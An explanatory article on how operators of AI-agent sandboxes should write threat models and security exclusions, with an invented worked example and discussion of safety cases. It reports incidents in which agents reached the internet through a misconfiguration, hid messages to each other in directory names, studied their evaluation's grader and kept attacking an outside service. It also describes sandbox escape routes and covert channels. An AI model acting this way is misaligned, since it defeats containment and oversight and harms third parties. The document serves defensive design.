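Lack of space is a weaker excuse for leaving out an exclusion, since Docker's documentation has a paragraph on shared skills and gVisor's covers side channels in two sentences. A short exclusion can also stay accurate longer than a list of settings. Readers can tell that VMScape falls outside the protection gVisor's developers promise, even though the developers didn't mention it.

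## How should a containment design state its exclusions?

An operator who runs agents in Firecracker on rented servers depends on the developers of Firecracker and Linux, a processor maker and a cloud company. Each leaves some threats for others to handle. The operator's statement has to collect these exclusions, the threats the design does not protect against. Customers need the statement to decide what to put in a sandbox, and engineers need it to work out quickly whether a newly published flaw defeats a protection the operator promised.

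### The parts of a statement

An operator writes the first three parts in this table once, for the whole design, and repeats the other seven for each exclusion.

| Part | What the operator writes |
|---|---|
| Assets | The data, credentials and machines to protect, and from what kind of harm |
| Attacker's abilities | Where the attacker starts, what they can bring and how long they can keep trying |
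| Boundary claimed | What code in the sandbox cannot do, and what crosses the boundary on purpose |
| Exclusion | An attack the claim leaves out, described narrowly enough to classify a new flaw |
| Reason | Accepted, assigned to another party, mitigated but not eliminated, or unmeasured |
| Assumption | What has to be true for the claim to hold despite the exclusion |
| Evidence | Tests and research for and against the assumption, with dates |
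| Compensating measure | What limits the harm if the assumption is false |
| Owner | A named person who can spend money or stop the service |
| Reopening event | Something observable that obliges the owner to decide again |

Docker usefully describes the boundary in two lists, one of what crosses into the microVM and one of what crosses back to the host.

The reason for an exclusion tells customers what kind of decision the operator made. An operator accepts a risk when it could do more to reduce it but thinks the drawbacks are too great. It can assign a risk to another party only if that party agrees, preferably in writing. Vercel rented its servers from Amazon but was still responsible for the host kernel that PwnEscape attacked. A risk is "mitigated but not eliminated" if working defences reduce it, and unmeasured if nobody has tested the defences on the machines in question.

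Unmeasured risks can easily be recorded as passes. To prevent this, Andronchik and Lokhmakov gave each of their tests one of five verdicts: pass, fail, partial, inconclusive or skipped. They never count an inconclusive result as a pass or a failure.

Operators should check each assumption on the running system. In July 2026, the testing company Irregular reported a problem with hacking exercises it had run on OpenAI's models. The models were told they had no internet access, but OpenAI says a misconfiguration let them reach the public internet. A single test connection from inside the environment would probably have revealed the error. Researchers tend to overlook such mistakes too. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in his survey assumes an honest policy author, and that none of the papers deals with errors in writing the policy.

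A warning without a clear owner may never reach anyone who can act on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of the company's teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled an incident on the same server on 5 July did not know about the message board. Their staff rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July the agents had built a new board by encoding messages in directory names.

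### Security targets in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria is an international standard that independent laboratories use to evaluate products such as smart cards and operating systems. The maker writes a security target, which describes the product and what the laboratory will check. This document lists threats to the product, assumptions about its surroundings and any security rules its users must follow. The maker then sets objectives for the product and for its surroundings, and shows which objectives deal with each threat, assumption and rule.

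A security target for Firecracker might list the threat that a guest reads another guest's disk image. The matching objective for Firecracker would be to give each guest access only to its own disk. If the maker assumes that administrators keep the host's kernel up to date, then updating the kernel is an objective for the administrators.

The laboratory accepts the assumptions without testing them, so the standard allows assumptions only about the product's surroundings, not its own behaviour. Firecracker's developers can assume a sound host because they don't supply one. A company that sells sandboxes on its own hosts supplies the kernel too, so it should test that assumption.

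Laboratories also rate how much time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack would need. A certified product may still have flaws that only an attacker stronger than the one it was tested against could exploit. AI models now make time and skill easier to obtain, so an old rating may underestimate current attackers.

A certificate can also depend on assumptions that many buyers would reject. In 2002, Microsoft obtained one for Windows 2000, but the requirements were written for cooperative users and casual attempts at intrusion, so a buyer who expected hostile users could learn very little from it.

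### Exclusions in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk, so a safety case doesn't have to show that nothing can go wrong. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety probably can't be achieved. Ideally, it would like a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

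Early proposals for regulating AI called for developers to provide evidence of safety but didn't specify what that evidence should look like. *Safety Cases* (2024) criticised this vagueness and raised the question of what assumptions lay behind the tests.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a long-term aim and doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only frontier reinforcement learning, not deployment.

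卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a proposed review in which a different staff member writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. Each senior leader on the review panel can veto the run. If someone finds a new problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI must start a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs.

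In a safety case, an exclusion becomes an assumption. Suppose an operator claims that one customer's code cannot read another customer's data. The operator argues that an attack would have to go through the hypervisor, the VMM, the host's network code or the shared hardware, and gives evidence that it has protected each route. Nobody can show that the hypervisor, KVM, has no unknown flaws, so the operator assumes that no attacker has a working exploit for one. The evidence then supports only the conditional claim that customers cannot read each other's data if this assumption is true.

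Specialists call evidence that undermines such an argument a defeater. A working exploit is a defeater because it shows the assumption to be false. The discovery that engineers tested a host with different settings is also a defeater, because it removes the support for the assumption. A defeater can also show that true evidence doesn't support the conclusion. An operator may correctly report that a filter allows only 55 system calls, but this doesn't show that the kernel code behind them is sound. A faulty test or weak inference doesn't make a system unsafe, but it removes the operator's grounds for calling it safe.

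The risks of several assumptions can add up. If *n* assumptions have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ of being false, then:

P(at least one is false) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

If an argument rests on six assumptions, each with an invented 3% chance of being false, the chance that the argument fails could be as high as 18%. This upper limit holds even if the failures are related.

### A worked statement

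Lockhouse is an invented service with invented figures. It runs agents' code for 60 customers on 20 hosts with AMD Zen 4 processors. Each job gets its own Firecracker microVM for up to four hours, and the agent has root inside the microVM. On a typical day, about 12 customers share each host. Lockhouse has turned off nested virtualisation, SMT and Firecracker's PCI support. It runs Firecracker under the jailer and reinstalls every host each night from a clean image.

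| Lockhouse's statement, 1 December 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Assets | Customers' code, files and credentials, and the hosts' own credentials. Lockhouse protects them from reading and alteration, but does not promise uninterrupted service. |
| Attacker's abilities | Has root in any number of microVMs, can bring a prepared exploit and can keep starting jobs for months. Has no staff account and no physical access. |
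| Boundary claimed | Code in a microVM cannot read or change data outside it, or connect to an address its customer has not approved. Customers' files, results and approved network traffic cross on purpose. The claim covers flaws whose fixes have been public for at least 72 hours. |

A complete statement would need entries beyond the six below, including one for data that an agent sends to an approved address.

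| 1. Hypervisor zero-day | |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | A flaw in KVM or Firecracker that lets a guest read or control the host, with no fix or a fix less than 72 hours old |
| Reason | Mitigated but not eliminated |
| Assumption | No attacker using the service has a working exploit for these hosts' settings |
| Evidence | A daily test that guests cannot open `/dev/kvm`; a ten-day attempt to break out in October, which failed |
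| Compensating measures | The jailer; nightly reinstallation; customers' credentials held in a proxy on another machine |
| Owner | Head of infrastructure |
| Reopening event | A new KVM or Firecracker advisory, an unexplained host crash, a request to turn on nesting or PCI, or a more capable model in the sandboxes |

Both pieces of evidence are weak. The daily test checks one setting, and the October attempt shows only that one team found no escape in ten days. Lockhouse gives the attempt's length and date, which makes it harder for readers to mistake it for proof. A more careful operator would split this entry in two, because the jailer confines an attacker who takes over Firecracker but not one who takes over KVM.

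| 2. Host network-stack zero-day | |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | A flaw in the host kernel's handling of guests' packets, with no fix or a fix less than 72 hours old |
| Reason | Accepted until 31 March 2027, when guests will lose their virtual network cards |
| Assumption | No packet that a guest can construct will expose or corrupt the host's memory |
| Evidence | For: the PwnEscape fix is active in every running kernel. Against: the fix's developer plans a fuller check |
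| Compensating measures | A firewall on separate equipment limits where an attacker can connect after an escape |
| Owner | Head of networking |
| Reopening event | A new flaw in the code that handles guests' packets, or a missed deadline |

This entry is separate from the hypervisor entry because flaws like PwnEscape are not in KVM and need different defences. The deadline keeps an accepted risk from becoming permanent through neglect. After March, guests will send their traffic to a proxy through vsock, the direct channel between guest and host. Lockhouse will then need a new entry for the vsock code.

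| 3. Transient execution between guests | |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | Reading another guest's or the host's data through predictors, caches or buffers, by a method that the current Linux and microcode defences do not stop |
| Reason | Mitigated but not eliminated |
| Assumption | The defences clear the state they are supposed to clear |
| Evidence | Linux lists the expected defences as active on every host; nobody has tried the attacks on these hosts |
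| Compensating measures | SMT off; job credentials expire after four hours |
| Owner | Head of infrastructure |
| Reopening event | A new processor advisory, a longer job limit, or a customer who wants to keep a long-lived key in a sandbox |

The four-hour limit is a weaker defence than it looks. L1TF Reloaded took about 14 hours on Google's machines, but it doesn't affect AMD processors. VMScape affects AMD's Zen 4 and took 18 minutes, so Lockhouse depends on the Linux fix to stop it. Expiring credentials help more, because a stolen credential soon becomes useless.

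| 4. Covert channels between agents | |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | Signalling between cooperating programs in different microVMs through caches, memory chips or other shared hardware |
| Reason | Accepted |
| Assumption | Customers do not rely on separate microVMs on one host to stop their agents from communicating |
| Evidence | Against: published channels carry hundreds of thousands of bits a second. Lockhouse has not asked its customers |
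| Compensating measures | Customers can mark two jobs "keep apart", and Lockhouse then runs them on different hosts |
| Owner | Head of product |
| Reopening event | Two separated agents exchange data by any route, or a customer reports relying on the separation |

This exclusion covers only hardware. If it were worded as "communication between agents", it would also exclude messages left on a shared package server, which is how OpenAI's agents communicated. Lockhouse can control its own servers, so messages that pass through them violate its claim.

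| 5. Rowhammer | |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | Bit flips caused by repeated reads, which alter the host's or another guest's memory |
| Reason | Unmeasured |
| Assumption | The memory's built-in defences and error correction turn attacks into corrected errors or crashes |
| Evidence | For: the supplier's description. Against: the *Phoenix* researchers bypassed the built-in defences on all 15 modules they tested. Nobody has tested Lockhouse's modules |
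| Compensating measures | An alert when a host corrects unusually many errors, followed by the host's removal from service |
| Owner | Head of hardware purchasing |
| Reopening event | Such an alert, an attack on the installed type of module, or a change of supplier |

Lockhouse could pay a specialist to attack a spare module and then replace "unmeasured" with the result. Until it does, customers can't tell whether the risk is small or nobody has tested for it.

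| 6. GPU access | |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | Any attack that involves a GPU |
| Reason | Assigned to the provider that runs jobs needing one |
| Assumption | The provider gives each job a whole GPU and clears its memory afterwards |
| Evidence | A signed statement from the provider, which Lockhouse has not checked |
| Compensating measures | Lockhouse sends only the files the job needs and a credential that expires with the job |
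| Owner | Head of partnerships, with a named contact at the provider |
| Reopening event | The provider starts sharing GPUs between jobs, an advisory affects its drivers, or Lockhouse installs its own GPUs |

### If each host serves one customer

With one customer per host, an attacker who exploits a hypervisor or network zero-day still controls the host but finds only that customer's jobs there. Lockhouse could then make the stronger claim that even an unpublished flaw in KVM does not by itself expose one customer's data to another. The attacker could still use the host's credentials and network access to reach other hosts, so those credentials would need their own entry.

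Attacks between guests, such as Spectre and Rowhammer, would also stay within one customer. Lockhouse might then turn off the guest-to-guest defences to gain speed, but it would still need the guest-to-host ones to protect the hosts' credentials. The security claim would also depend on job placement, so Lockhouse would need evidence that its scheduler never mixes customers on a host and that each host is reinstalled before another customer uses it.

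The covert-channel entry would hardly change, because two agents of the same customer could still share a host. Customers would still have to mark such agents "keep apart", and each customer who did so would need at least two hosts. The GPU entry wouldn't change, because GPU jobs run on another company's machines.

Sixty customers would need at least 60 hosts instead of 20. As a compromise, Lockhouse could give separate hosts only to the customers with the most valuable data and publish two versions of its statement.

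### A vague sentence and a precise one

A company in Lockhouse's position might write, "Our hardware-isolated microVMs protect against most advanced attacks, although no system is completely secure." No event could prove this false, because the company can count any new processor flaw either among the "most advanced attacks" or among the ways in which no system is secure.

A more precise version would be: "We do not promise to stop code in one microVM from reading another's data through the shared processor if the fix for the method has been public for less than 72 hours. On request, we will move a customer's jobs to a separate host within one day." A customer with a valuable key can decide whether to request a separate host. If such an attack succeeds a week after the fix came out, Lockhouse has broken its promise.

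Contest organisers need precise exclusions because they have to judge real entries. According to Rashidi, the 2026 Pwn2Own contest in Berlin excluded attacks on coding agents that required an "unsafe or permission-less" mode. It also excluded jailbreaks, which make a model ignore its rules, unless they crossed a security boundary. An entry had to work through a common use of the agent. Operators can test their own exclusions by asking two engineers to decide separately which of several recent flaws are excluded, then rewriting any exclusion on which they disagree.

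### Do exclusions excuse weak design?

Companies can use exclusions to avoid fixing problems, since marking a risk "accepted" is easier than redesigning a network. The Windows 2000 certificate shows how much a vendor can narrow a claim while keeping it true.

To guard against this, the operator can apply all the exclusions together and list the attacks that the claim still covers. If the list is almost empty, the design is weak, however careful the wording. Lockhouse's claim still covers Copy Fail, Januscape and PwnEscape from 72 hours after their fixes came out, and every connection to an unapproved address. OpenAI's dissenting report and individual vetoes also make it harder for a team to approve its own excuses.

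These checks depend on employees of the company that benefits from approval. Customers can read the list of exclusions but usually can't inspect the hosts. The OpenAI guidelines would give auditors enough access to verify a safety case. A small operator may not be able to afford an outside audit, in which case its customers have to rely on its word.

### Do they guide attackers?

An attacker learns little from reading that Lockhouse accepts covert channels. Research on these channels is public, as are the source code of Linux and Firecracker and the advisories for both. Customers gain more from the disclosure, because they can't easily find out how Lockhouse has combined these parts.

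The public statement can list the kinds of attack, the reasons and the promised times, but Lockhouse should keep host addresses, exact kernel versions and the results of failed defences in an internal version.

Agents also read documentation. During the July intrusion, some of OpenAI's agents found the paper and code for their evaluation online and used them to work out how it graded answers. They kept attacking Hugging Face partly to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the evaluation didn't include. Operators should therefore keep the internal version of the exclusions out of any repository or shared drive that a sandbox can reach. An attacker can still learn from the public version that the best time to attack is within 72 hours of a fix, but Lockhouse can't remove that information without also hiding it from customers.

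### What if nobody can estimate the probability?

Nobody knows how likely it is that an attacker has an unpublished KVM exploit, and a record without known escapes doesn't show that the risk is low. Suppose Lockhouse's 20 hosts have run for five years, or 100 host-years, without a known escape. If each host had a 3% chance of an escape per year, and hosts were independent, there would still be about a 5% chance of no escapes in that time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, the chance of at least one escape across the 20 hosts in the next year would be 46% (1 − 0.97²⁰). The record is even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because the hosts aren't really independent (one exploit works on all of them) and Lockhouse may have missed an escape.

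Operators who haven't estimated the probability of an escape can still decide by calculating how high it would have to be to change their decision. If 40 extra hosts cost $400,000 a year and an escape would cost Lockhouse $5 million more on a shared host than on a separate one, separate hosts pay for themselves once the yearly chance of an escape exceeds 8%. The owner then only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 8%.

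The record is compatible with a yearly risk of 46%, so it can't settle the question in this case. The $5 million is also a guess, and much of the harm would fall on customers rather than Lockhouse. The calculation shows the owner's judgement, which may still be wrong. If the potential loss would ruin the company or its customers, the owner should choose separate hosts without waiting for a better estimate.

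### Can an agent turn an exclusion into the likeliest route?

Operators often accept a risk because attackers have easier options, but that reason weakens each time an operator closes one of them. Side-channel attacks seem unlikely when agents can use a shared package server instead, but may become attractive once the server is gone and the kernel is fully patched. An agent looking for a way out will try whatever options remain, whereas preventing one ordinary hardware fault doesn't make another more likely.

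The intrusion at Hugging Face showed how persistent agents can be. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI says the agents rarely gave up, and that some tried increasingly risky approaches as they put in more effort. An operator can reduce the pressure to take such risks by removing impossible tasks or giving agents an acceptable way to stop.

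Operators can also review their exclusions whenever they close an easier route or introduce a more capable model. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, in its research clusters, OpenAI paused model activity that could run code or reach the internet, and later assessed each workload before letting it resume.

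Another precaution is to test the excluded routes by attacking them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes using the company's strongest models to attack its own containment. The models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines and communication between isolated tasks. Of these kinds of attack, Lockhouse excludes only escapes through flaws that have no fix or a fix less than 72 hours old, and signalling through shared hardware.

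Such a test applies only to the models and methods the testers used, and a later model may find something they missed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and adds monitoring, as well as training without live internet access. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, but an agent with a prepared kernel exploit could copy a key long before that.
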